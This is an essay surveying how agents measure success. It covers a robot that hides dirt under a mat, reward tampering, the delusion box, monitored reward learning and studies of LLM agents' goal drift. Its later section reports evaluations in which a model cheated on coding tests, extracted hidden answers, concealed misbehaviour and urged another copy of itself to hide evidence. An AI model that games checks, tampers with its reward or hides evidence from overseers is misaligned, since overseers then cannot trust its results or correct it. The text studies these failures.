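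A robot that values the state of the floor, as far as it can infer it, compares 0.8 with 0 and scrubs. If it then gets a "clean" reading, the probability that the floor is clean is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.78} \approx 0.97$$

If the reading is "dirty", the probability that the floor is clean is $0.04/0.22$, or about 18%, and the robot should scrub again. If scrubbing never makes a clean floor dirty, a second scrub raises that probability to about 84% before the robot takes another reading.

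The same "clean" reading therefore means a 97% chance of success after scrubbing and no chance after covering. So the robot needs a record of what it did and a model of what its actions and sensors do, as well as its readings and a standard to judge them by.

"Valuing the inferred state" is ambiguous, though. Before it looks, the robot expects its confidence after scrubbing to average $0.78 \times 0.97 + 0.22 \times 0.18$, which is about 0.8 again. As long as it updates correctly, it cannot expect to raise its confidence just by looking. But if it could cover the dirt and replace its memory of covering with a memory of scrubbing, its confidence would then average about 97%. A robot that valued its own future confidence would do this, while one that judged the plan by its present model would not, because that model predicts a dirty floor and a false memory.

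### Beliefs that experience cannot correct

Everything so far assumes that the robot knows what the mat does. Suppose instead that it believes covering cleans the floor. To find out whether experience would correct this, compare the belief that covering cleans with the belief that covering only hides the dirt. After $k$ coverings with readings $o_1, \dots, o_k$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{cleans} \mid o_1, \dots, o_k)}{P(\text{hides} \mid o_1, \dots, o_k)} = \frac{P(\text{cleans})}{P(\text{hides})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(o_i \mid \text{cleans})}{P(o_i \mid \text{hides})}$$

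If both beliefs predict a "clean" reading 99% of the time, each reading multiplies the odds between them by 1. The odds are therefore the same after a million coverings as before the first, and the robot keeps covering dirt because doing so is fully justified by its own standards.

Even a small difference in the predictions would help. Suppose that, if covering a floor cleans it, the sensor should read "clean" only 95% of the time, as it does on other clean floors. The actual readings are "clean" slightly more often than that, which favours the belief that the mat hides the dirt. On average, the robot would need about 190 coverings to move from even odds to odds of 100 to 1, and it would leave many floors dirty in the meantime.

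### How much feedback is enough

Partial monitoring, a branch of learning theory, gives a general account of how well a learner can do when it never sees its own losses. In a finite game, the learner knows two tables, one listing the loss and the other the signal it receives for each combination of action and outcome. An opponent secretly fixes the outcomes in advance. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks an action and sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

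*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification that other researchers had nearly finished. Every finite game belongs to one of four classes, depending on how fast regret grows when the learner plays as well as possible against the worst outcomes. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Growth of regret | Regret over a million rounds |
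|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

In the easy and hard classes, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does about as well as the best single action, which it never does in a hopeless game.

Their main example is a simple spam filter. The filter loses 1 point for each message it misclassifies, and gets no feedback on which ones those were. It can also answer "don't know", which loses $c$ points but reveals whether the message was spam. If $c$ is zero, the game is trivial, because the filter can always give that answer without losing points. The game is easy if $c$ is above zero but at most one half, and hard if $c$ is larger. Without the "don't know" option it is hopeless, because the filter gets the same signal whatever it answers.

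The threshold is one half because guessing the more common kind of message is wrong at most half the time. If $c$ is above one half, "don't know" is never the best answer, and the filter gives it only to get information. If $c$ is below one half, "don't know" is the best answer when the two kinds are about equally common, which is also when the filter most needs the information. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) similarly distinguishes easy games from hard ones by whether getting information adds a little loss or a lot.

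A rough calculation shows where $T^{2/3}$ comes from. Suppose the filter outputs "don't know" for the first $m$ messages and then settles on a guess. The loss from the first stage is proportional to $m$. That stage leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the filter's estimate of how common spam is, which can add about $T/\sqrt{m}$ to the loss over the remaining messages. The total, $m + T/\sqrt{m}$, is lowest when $m$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, which makes the total proportional to $T^{2/3}$ too.

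The theory also shows that an agent with poor sensors can sometimes choose well, because it has to estimate only the differences between the losses of its actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that in some easy games the learner cannot estimate the losses themselves. Similarly, a heating controller whose sensor is off by an unknown constant amount cannot find out how warm the room is, but it can find out which of two settings makes the room warmer. If its goal were to make the room as warm as possible, the sensor's error would not affect its choice.

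In the mat example, by contrast, the robot cannot learn from its readings whether covering cleans the floor. Imagine one world in which covering always cleans the floor and another in which it never does, with the same readings in both. In the first world, scrubbing every day yields 0.2 fewer clean floors a day than covering. In the second, covering every day yields 0.8 fewer than scrubbing. Because the readings are the same, the robot cannot adapt its behaviour to the world it is in. The best compromise is to cover on a fifth of the days and scrub on the rest, but the robot's regret still grows by an average of 0.16 clean floors a day in either world, for as long as it works.

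The classification covers only games with a finite set of actions, whereas a heater's power can vary continuously. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends it to a wider family of games but leaves open the case of continuous actions. More importantly, the classification assumes that the learner knows the tables. If a robot has never considered that a mat might hide dirt, its tables don't include that possibility, so it cannot work out that its game is hopeless.

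### When rewards go missing

In partial monitoring, each round starts afresh, but in most real tasks an agent's actions affect what it can do and see later. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, therefore proposed a reinforcement learning model in which every step has a reward but the agent cannot always see it. Their example is a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while nobody is home, no one scolds it, though the spill is just as bad as it would be with the owner there.

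In the model, the environment generates a reward $r$, and a separate process called the monitor determines what the agent sees of it. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of $r$, including the rewards it does not see, minus any penalties for being monitored. This difficulty differs from the one in a POMDP, where the state is partly hidden, because the household robot can know that there is water on the floor and still not know how bad that is.

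An agent that treats a missing reward as zero can prefer the worse option. Suppose there are three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B brings rewards of −10 and +2, for a total of −8, and a round trip between B and C brings −1 and +1, for a total of 0. The second trip is better. But if the agent can switch the monitor off whenever a negative reward is due, and counts the rewards it does not see as zero, the first trip appears better, with a total of 2 instead of 1.

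Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour on a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, some squares took away 10, and the agent lost 0.2 points each time it asked to see its reward for a step. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for monitoring when it was about to reach the goal. An agent that learned only from the steps where it saw its reward ended up asking for monitoring all the time. The method that worked kept an average of the rewards the agent had seen for each action in each square, and used that average whenever the reward was missing. It also worked when the agent had to walk to a button to switch monitoring on or off. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that could always see them learned up to twice as fast.

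The successful agent has an internal success measure in a fuller sense than most of the systems described so far. It learned the measure from outside, but it still uses the measure to rank results when nobody supplies a reward.

An agent may have to make a poor move to get this information. In an experiment from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent could collect either a small coin or a large one that was farther away. It could see what the coins were worth only after pressing a button, which was a poor move. An agent that assumed the best about anything it had not seen took the small coin, because it imagined both were equally valuable and the small one was closer.

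An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) recommends assuming the worst about these rewards once the agent has tried hard enough to observe them. Suppose one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never observe. The agent should take the gold, even though the third path may lead to a more valuable treasure. This protects it against the worst case, but it will never find out whether the treasure was there.

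Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tried a less pessimistic approach with a robot that waters plants. They trained a neural network to predict rewards, so that the robot could apply what it learned where it was monitored to places where it was not. This allowed nearly optimal behaviour in some tasks that no agent could solve by treating each state separately. It also caused mistakes when the unmonitored places differed in ways that mattered, as they might if a robot that had learned to water ferns had to water a cactus. To make the robot more careful, they trained many reward models and chose its behaviour using the average of the few lowest predictions.

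These methods would not help the robot with the mat, because it cannot tell a false "clean" reading from a true one. The proof that the averaging method learns the best policy assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the correct reward or none. An agent can easily recognise a missing reward and respond with caution or look for more information.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), considered the extreme case, in which an agent can write its own observations. They imagined a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent chooses a program $d_t$ for the box, and the box turns the real observation $o^e_t$ into the one that the agent receives:

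$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

They compared four idealised agents, each with unlimited computing power and a different quantity to maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching its goal early | Yes, to write the observations that count as reaching it |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make them predictable |
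| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they worked out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let $p$ be that probability and $\bar{r}$ the average reward for honest work, where the maximum is 1. Using the box brings an average of at least $p$. Not using it brings at most $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$, even if honest work earned the maximum in every environment without a box. Using it is therefore better once

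$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because observations it creates itself teach it nothing about the world behind the box. But this does not make it useful for the tasks people want done. For example, it would study the dirt on a floor but have no reason to remove it.

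Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and support them with arguments, not full proofs. They also note that, of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still watch the world, because the reward is only one part of what it observes. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world to achieve their aims.

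That difference matters once the environment can harm the agent by altering its program. Ring and Orseau argued that in that case, under reasonable conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent would behave just like one whose only task was to survive. It can give itself the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so it needs to attend to the world only to protect that program.

The result for the goal-seeking agent depends on defining its goal as a function of observations alone. Under that definition, an agent that writes the observations its goal requires has reached the goal. Agents whose preferences apply to observations, as in the common formulation of active inference, have the same incentive to write their own observations.

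### Valuing what the model describes

The obvious response is to define the goal differently. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, in *Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history and then apply its utility function to the model's variables. In a POMDP, the agent would choose the action with the highest

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid b, a)\,U(s')$$

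where $U$ ranks states of the world. Observations affect the choice only by changing the belief $b$. When an agent like this considers the delusion box, its model predicts that the box would change what it sees and leave everything else as it was. If $U$ is about floors, the box is worthless. The robot that scrubs because it values the inferred state of the floor follows this rule.

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed the idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2019. They distinguish tampering with the inputs to a reward function, as the mat does, from tampering with the function itself, as a robot would if it edited its scoring program to give full marks for dirty floors. One remedy for the first problem is to base rewards on a model's estimate of the state. For the second, they recommend that the agent judge plans by its current reward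 function. A plan to edit the scoring program would then score badly because it leads to a dirty floor.

The same behaviour can fit a goal about the world or a goal about observations. A person who refuses to spend the rest of their life in a perfect virtual reality seems to care about the world and not just their experiences. One could still say that they care only about experiences by adding a special dislike of the experience of entering the simulation, but this is contrived. For a thermostat, however, saying that it values a particular reading is at least as simple as saying that it values a warm room. An agent that does not know it can deceive its sensors also behaves the same under either description, so observers may learn which one fits only when the agent discovers that it can.

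### Models that are wrong or change

Hibbard's proposal helps only as far as the agent's model is accurate, as he accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he writes, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards this as a much simpler failure than an agent corrupting its own reward, and in one sense it is, since more evidence would normally correct it. But the robot that believes mats clean floors has no such evidence, so it leaves the dirt in place even though it values the state of the floor, as the proposal requires.

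No agent can model everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent in the real world has to rely on models that fit inside the world they describe. Any such model leaves things out, and some of them may affect whether the agent achieves its goal.

It is also unclear how to train an agent to value a clean floor rather than a "clean" reading. If trainers reward every "clean" reading, they reward both aims equally. They can separate the two only by using cases where the reading is wrong and someone knows it, such as when a person has lifted a mat and found dirt underneath. Similarly, if researchers use the sensor's readings as labels to train a probe for a "clean floor" signal inside the robot, the probe may instead find the signal for "the sensor will read clean".

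John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people mostly value variables in their own models of the world, rather than things they observe directly. To give a machine such a goal, somebody has to specify which part of the machine's model corresponds to the variable in the person's model. This is easy in a simple partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for a floor-cleaning robot, because the designer has labelled one of the states "clean". In a learned model, the state might be a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, none of which corresponds to what the owner means by a clean floor.

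An agent's goal may refer to a variable in its model that doesn't correspond to anything in the world. In the early nineteenth century, many doctors blamed disease on miasma, a harmful vapour from rotting matter. Suppose an engineer had built a machine to keep a house free of miasma. The goal would have been clear in the engineer's model, and the machine might have done some good by removing rubbish. If the machine later replaced its model with one that included bacteria and no miasma, its utility function would refer to something its model no longer contained. It could go on removing bad smells or start killing bacteria. The engineer would presumably want it to kill bacteria, but only because the engineer wanted the people in the house to be healthy, and the machine's goal did not include health.

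People face this problem too when they learn that something they cared about doesn't exist. They usually manage to revise their goals, often by asking why they cared about it. A machine could do the same only if it had some record of the reasons for its goals.

### What more evidence can add

People, like machines, evaluate evidence instead of outcomes. A person who looks into the room sees a tidy mat, just as the robot does, and a person who trusts a biased thermometer will also sit in a room at 18°C. People also influence their own evidence, for example by not weighing themselves after a holiday.

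For both people and machines, the evidence of an outcome can sometimes be the outcome itself. If a person takes a painkiller only to stop feeling pain, then feeling no pain is arguably the outcome and not just evidence of it. If they want the injury to heal, what they feel is again only evidence. Similarly, if a thermostat's goal were to keep its reading at 20, the reading would be the outcome. Whether the biased thermostat is failing therefore depends on whether its goal, or the goal an observer ascribes to it, is to keep the reading at 20 or the room at 20.

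A second sensor can narrow the gap between what an agent measures and what it has achieved. Suppose the robot adds a sensor with the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, two "clean" readings after scrubbing raise its confidence from 97.4% to 99.7%. If they fail together, perhaps because both need good light, the second reading adds nothing. If both view the floor from above, neither can detect dirt under the mat. A scale under the dust bin would be more useful, because it would register no added dirt when the robot covers the floor.

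An intervention can show which of two beliefs is right when passive readings fit both. The robot could lift the mat. A technician could put the thermostat's sensor in melting ice, see that it reads 2°C instead of 0°C, and subtract 2 from later readings. This test still depends on something outside the sensor, because the technician must already know the temperature of melting ice. *Intelligent Agents* treats actions of this kind, such as looking both ways before crossing a road, as part of acting rationally.

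But the agent has to have some doubt to begin with. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that covering cleans the floor. Covering then looks better than scrubbing, at 0.9 clean floors a day against 0.8. If it lifts the mat once and learns the truth, it can cover from then on if covering works and scrub if it does not, for an average of

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$$

Looking gains the robot 0.08 clean floors on every later day, which would soon outweigh the effort. If the robot is 100% sure, the same calculation gives a gain of zero, so it never lifts the mat.

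An inspector may doubt the robot's success when the robot does not, because the inspector may consider possibilities missing from the robot's model and may have sensors the robot lacks. But the inspector also has only evidence of the outcome, and it can share the robot's blind spots. A robot that hides a spill from an absent owner makes this evidence misleading, as does an AI agent that passes a test without doing the task. The robot also receives the inspector's verdict as just one more observation. If it values the verdict rather than the state of the floor, it has a reason to choose a lenient inspector.

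No agent can test which of two beliefs is true if both predict the same results for every sensor, intervention and observer. Some philosophers would say that such beliefs do not really differ. The belief that there is dirt under a mat can be tested, because the dirt eventually smells and someone eventually moves the mat. The robot has difficulty testing it because it can sense and try only a few things itself, and it may be in another house by the time someone lifts the mat.

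## How current AI agents fit the definition

The robot that covers dirt with a mat has a goal, even though it is wrong about whether it has reached that goal. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton doubts that large language models have a goal at all. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is "not a substantive goal", because the predictions don't influence which tokens arrive. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has no way to tell in ordinary use whether its output was right.

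This is a fair description of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from existing text. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts. But developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answer $y$ to a task $x$, and training adjusts the weights to increase

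$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)]$$

The reward $R$ depends on what the model writes. For example, it might be 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls this kind of training a fundamental transformation in how people build and use language models. An LLM agent's output also has effects outside the text when the agent runs a program or edits a file.

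Patel suggested to Sutton that a model which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting math problems right. Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

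Given that concession, it is hard to deny that an agent has a goal when it spends hours editing a program until the tests pass. The agent would also be goal-seeking by Sutton's own 2016 account, because we understand it better in terms of its outcomes than its weights.

The part of Sutton's objection that still holds is mostly about learning. He told Patel that language models will not change when something unexpected happens. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

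### Not able or not trying

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not have used the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They score a model by how much of its ability it uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

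$R_{\text{actual}}$ is how well the model does, $R_{\text{random}}$ is how well random choices would do, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure each one as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. One reading of a 7.5 cm block is typically off by 0.75 cm, while the average of nine readings is typically off by only 0.25 cm, so measuring repeatedly helps the model identify the two tallest blocks.

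To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers gave each model the separate task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers, choosing blocks based on height estimates with errors like the model's. With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. If a model measured well enough to average 16.2 cm but its towers averaged 15.9 cm, its score would be $(15.9 - 15)/(16.2 - 15)$, or 0.75.

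Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

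The score did differ from plain performance. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height, with one action in five going wrong at random. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than the others in the larger task, so it scored lower.

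Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told in the system prompt to "really go for it", and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability.

However, developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early could then be balancing its task against brevity, rather than pursuing the task badly. Similarly, the heating controller that settles below 20°C could be either bad at reaching that temperature or also aiming to save energy. Everitt and colleagues accept this and claim to measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They compare this to animals, which always weigh a task against saving energy.

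### Keeping count

Newer models can do far more than those, but tests from 2026 still find gaps between what they can do and how well they pursue a goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a given number of items, from 10 to 100, in a software project's files. They made each item fairly easy to find so that a failure would more likely reflect a lack of persistence. An outside program, the verifier, counted the distinct valid items, and an agent succeeded only if it reached the target.

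In a simple loop, gpt-5.4 succeeded in 31% of the tasks. In a loop built with a different framework, it succeeded in 17%, and about two-thirds of its submissions were duplicates. Preventing an agent from stopping early was not enough, because an agent that loses track of what it has found can keep submitting the same items. With an added controller that recorded which items the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen, success rose to between 69% and 78% across the three models tested, and the duplicates disappeared.

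Commercial coding agents did better than the simple loops but had the same weakness. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running gpt-5.4, completed many of the tasks with 50 items. With 100 items, they completed only 3 of 9 tasks in each condition.

This may not be a failure of persistence, since an agent that lacks the ability to remember what it has done over 180 steps may still be trying as hard as it can. But the language model was also poor at judging how far it had got, and the controller supplied that judgement. An important part of the success measure was therefore internal to the agent only if the agent includes the controller as well as the model.

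Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for things that might distract an agent from its goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, move through grids with walls to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to how a particular grid looked. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

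The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Keys usually matter in games of this kind, so the model may have learned in training to treat them as worth having, which would be a kind of goal, though not the one in its instructions.

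### Keeping to the goal

An agent may also start with the right goal and drift away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which sets up an agent's role, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal without this pressure, minus the share with it. For example, shares of 80% without pressure and 60% with it would give a score of 0.2.

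All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to lower emissions and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. The models seemed to drift mainly because they continued the pattern of their own earlier actions. Filling the context with the same amount of meaningless text caused much less drift. The researchers call their evidence for the pattern explanation only suggestive.

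Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under similar pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others stated the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

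The researchers also let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A thermostat passes this test trivially, because it follows the dial and has no record of its past behaviour to imitate.

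Goals left over from training can compete with the instructions too. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments with arguments for the opposite value. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by not rechecking users' login tokens, and the comments favoured security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction in all ten runs at first, but by the ninth task it broke it in all ten. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model hardly drifted from the instruction.

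Comments that argued against security had little effect on the agent, which suggests that training had left the model with a preference for security. The agent may have treated a comment about a security review as evidence of what the code's owner wanted, but that would not explain why the opposing comments had so little effect. Not every model showed the same preference. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy when the comments argued for more useful data.

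An LLM agent's goals can come from outside it, including from the user who writes the task and the developer who trains the model. Little research has examined which goals models pick when nobody supplies one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment, adapted from cognitive science, in which people and models chose what to practise. The people typically learned broadly and made steady progress. Some models exploited the reward instead, and others performed poorly throughout.

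Together, these experiments make it reasonable to call LLM agents purposeful. The agents change their actions when the outcome requires it, and they pursue a goal better when it is stated more clearly. But the goal in the prompt is often only one influence on their behaviour, and knowing it is not enough to predict what an agent will do over a long task.

### Adapting with fixed weights

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Patel argued that an LLM agent can still learn, because models adjust within their context window, the text they can take into account at one time. For example, a model may start on a mathematics problem, detect that its approach is wrong and try another.

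In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can also learn from numerical rewards alone. They gave GPT-4.1 a hundred puzzles in which it had to make 24 from four given numbers. They added each attempt to the next prompt, with a number labelled "Reward" after each step but no advice about what had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 itself set the rewards by rating, in response to a separate prompt, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, on a scale from 0 to 3.

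| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| Model reflects in words on its attempts | 44% |
| Model criticises and revises its answers in words | 47% |
| Independent attempts, best one selected | 49% |
| Earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt | 90% |

In the last figure, a puzzle counts as solved if any of 50 attempts was right, so the figure overstates how often the model's latest answer was correct. But the independent attempts had a similar advantage, because the researchers used the true answer to select the best one.

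Further tests suggest that the rewards mattered. The model did much worse when it was asked only for an answer different from its earlier ones, without being given rewards. It also did worse when the prompt included only its last three attempts. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments, the reward came from the game, and this method did about 20% better than the alternatives after enough attempts.

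In another model, Qwen3-32B, 29% of the attention heads examined during a writing task showed a correlation between attention to an earlier attempt and that attempt's reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This shows that the reward affects, or at least correlates with, what the model attends to, but not that those heads improve the next answer.

Whether this is learning depends on what one counts as the policy. Song and colleagues write the choice of action as

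$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(S_t, C_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the current situation and $C_t$ is the record of earlier attempts. The weights $\theta$ never change. If the policy is the rule that turns the whole history into an action, then it stays the same too. But if it is the rule that turns the current situation into an action, it changes as $C_t$ grows.

Suppose an LLM agent ran a household's heating and kept a log. After reading that half power had left the room at only 18°C on a mild day, it could choose a higher setting on the next mild day, which an ordinary thermostat cannot do. But if somebody deleted the log, the agent would start again with half power.

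Stored memory makes such changes last longer. An agent can save notes to a file and read them weeks later, after the original conversation has left its context window. This still differs from what Sutton wants, which is for experience to keep changing the system itself. Stored memory also depends on the agent saving the right things. Cai and colleagues tested agents with added memory systems and found that memory could help, but the agents still did not reliably track their progress.

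The definition requires adaptation that serves the goal, but context can also change an agent's behaviour in ways that don't serve it. When GPT-4.1 improved at puzzles, it was responding to a record that included a score for each attempt. The models that copied GPT-4o mini's bad investments were also responding to a record, but theirs mostly contained examples of what an agent had done.

### Passing the check

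LLM agents have better access to their results than most of the systems described so far. A coding agent can run its program and read the output, whereas the robot cannot check for dirt under a mat. But someone still has to decide what output counts as success, and an agent can satisfy that criterion without doing what its owner wanted.

The clearest evidence comes from the June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for ten hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding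 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

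The estimate depends enormously on what one does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR's three estimates are much further apart, partly because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

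Passing hidden tests is a proxy for being a working program. Suppose that 95% of working programs and 10% of faulty ones pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that the program works by $0.95/0.10$, or 9.5. If the agent has seen the tests and can write a program to fit them, nearly all its faulty programs will pass too, so a pass is almost no evidence that the program works. The mat made the robot's sensor readings uninformative in the same way.

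An agent that cheats by finding a way around a hidden test is still pursuing a goal, and with considerable skill. We can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it is trying to pass the check than by assuming that it is trying to write a good program. In August 2026, METR reported that agents involved in one security incident seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked. But passing checks may not be a fixed goal of these models. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

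It is harder to tell whether the model distinguishes between passing the check and achieving the outcome. METR noticed that it reasoned a lot about the evaluation environment and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. An agent has more reason to hide a result if it somehow represents that its overseers would reject that result. But the model could also have learned to hide such things because doing so worked in training, without representing anybody's wishes.

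Evaluators see only the cheating they detect. METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so open, and would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR's report was also limited as a check on OpenAI because the company had to approve the text, although METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

### The four views applied

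AlphaGo's policy network, which needs no reward once trained, is a useful comparison for an LLM agent. It observes the whole board, so it doesn't share the LLM agent's difficulty in finding out what its actions have done, but it can pursue only one goal.

An LLM agent meets the original definition better than this network does, because it can change its approach in response to the results of its attempts. Some language models also have internal signals of whether an answer is correct, though nobody has shown that one such signal guides them across all their tasks. The test results and counters that an agent relies on are often in the surrounding software, so whether it has an internal measure depends partly on whether that software counts as part of the agent.

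The other views depend on different facts. If goals are ascribed by an observer, the observer may have to replace "it wants to do the task" with "it wants to pass the check". On the ownership view, Barandiaran and Almendros's objection that a language model generates no norms of its own still applies when the model runs in a loop, though some of its behaviour is its own if learning is enough for ownership. An LLM agent has much more of Chai and Railton's seven capacities than either of the simpler systems, though self-monitoring is among its weaker ones.

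| View | Thermostat | Trained game-playing policy | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
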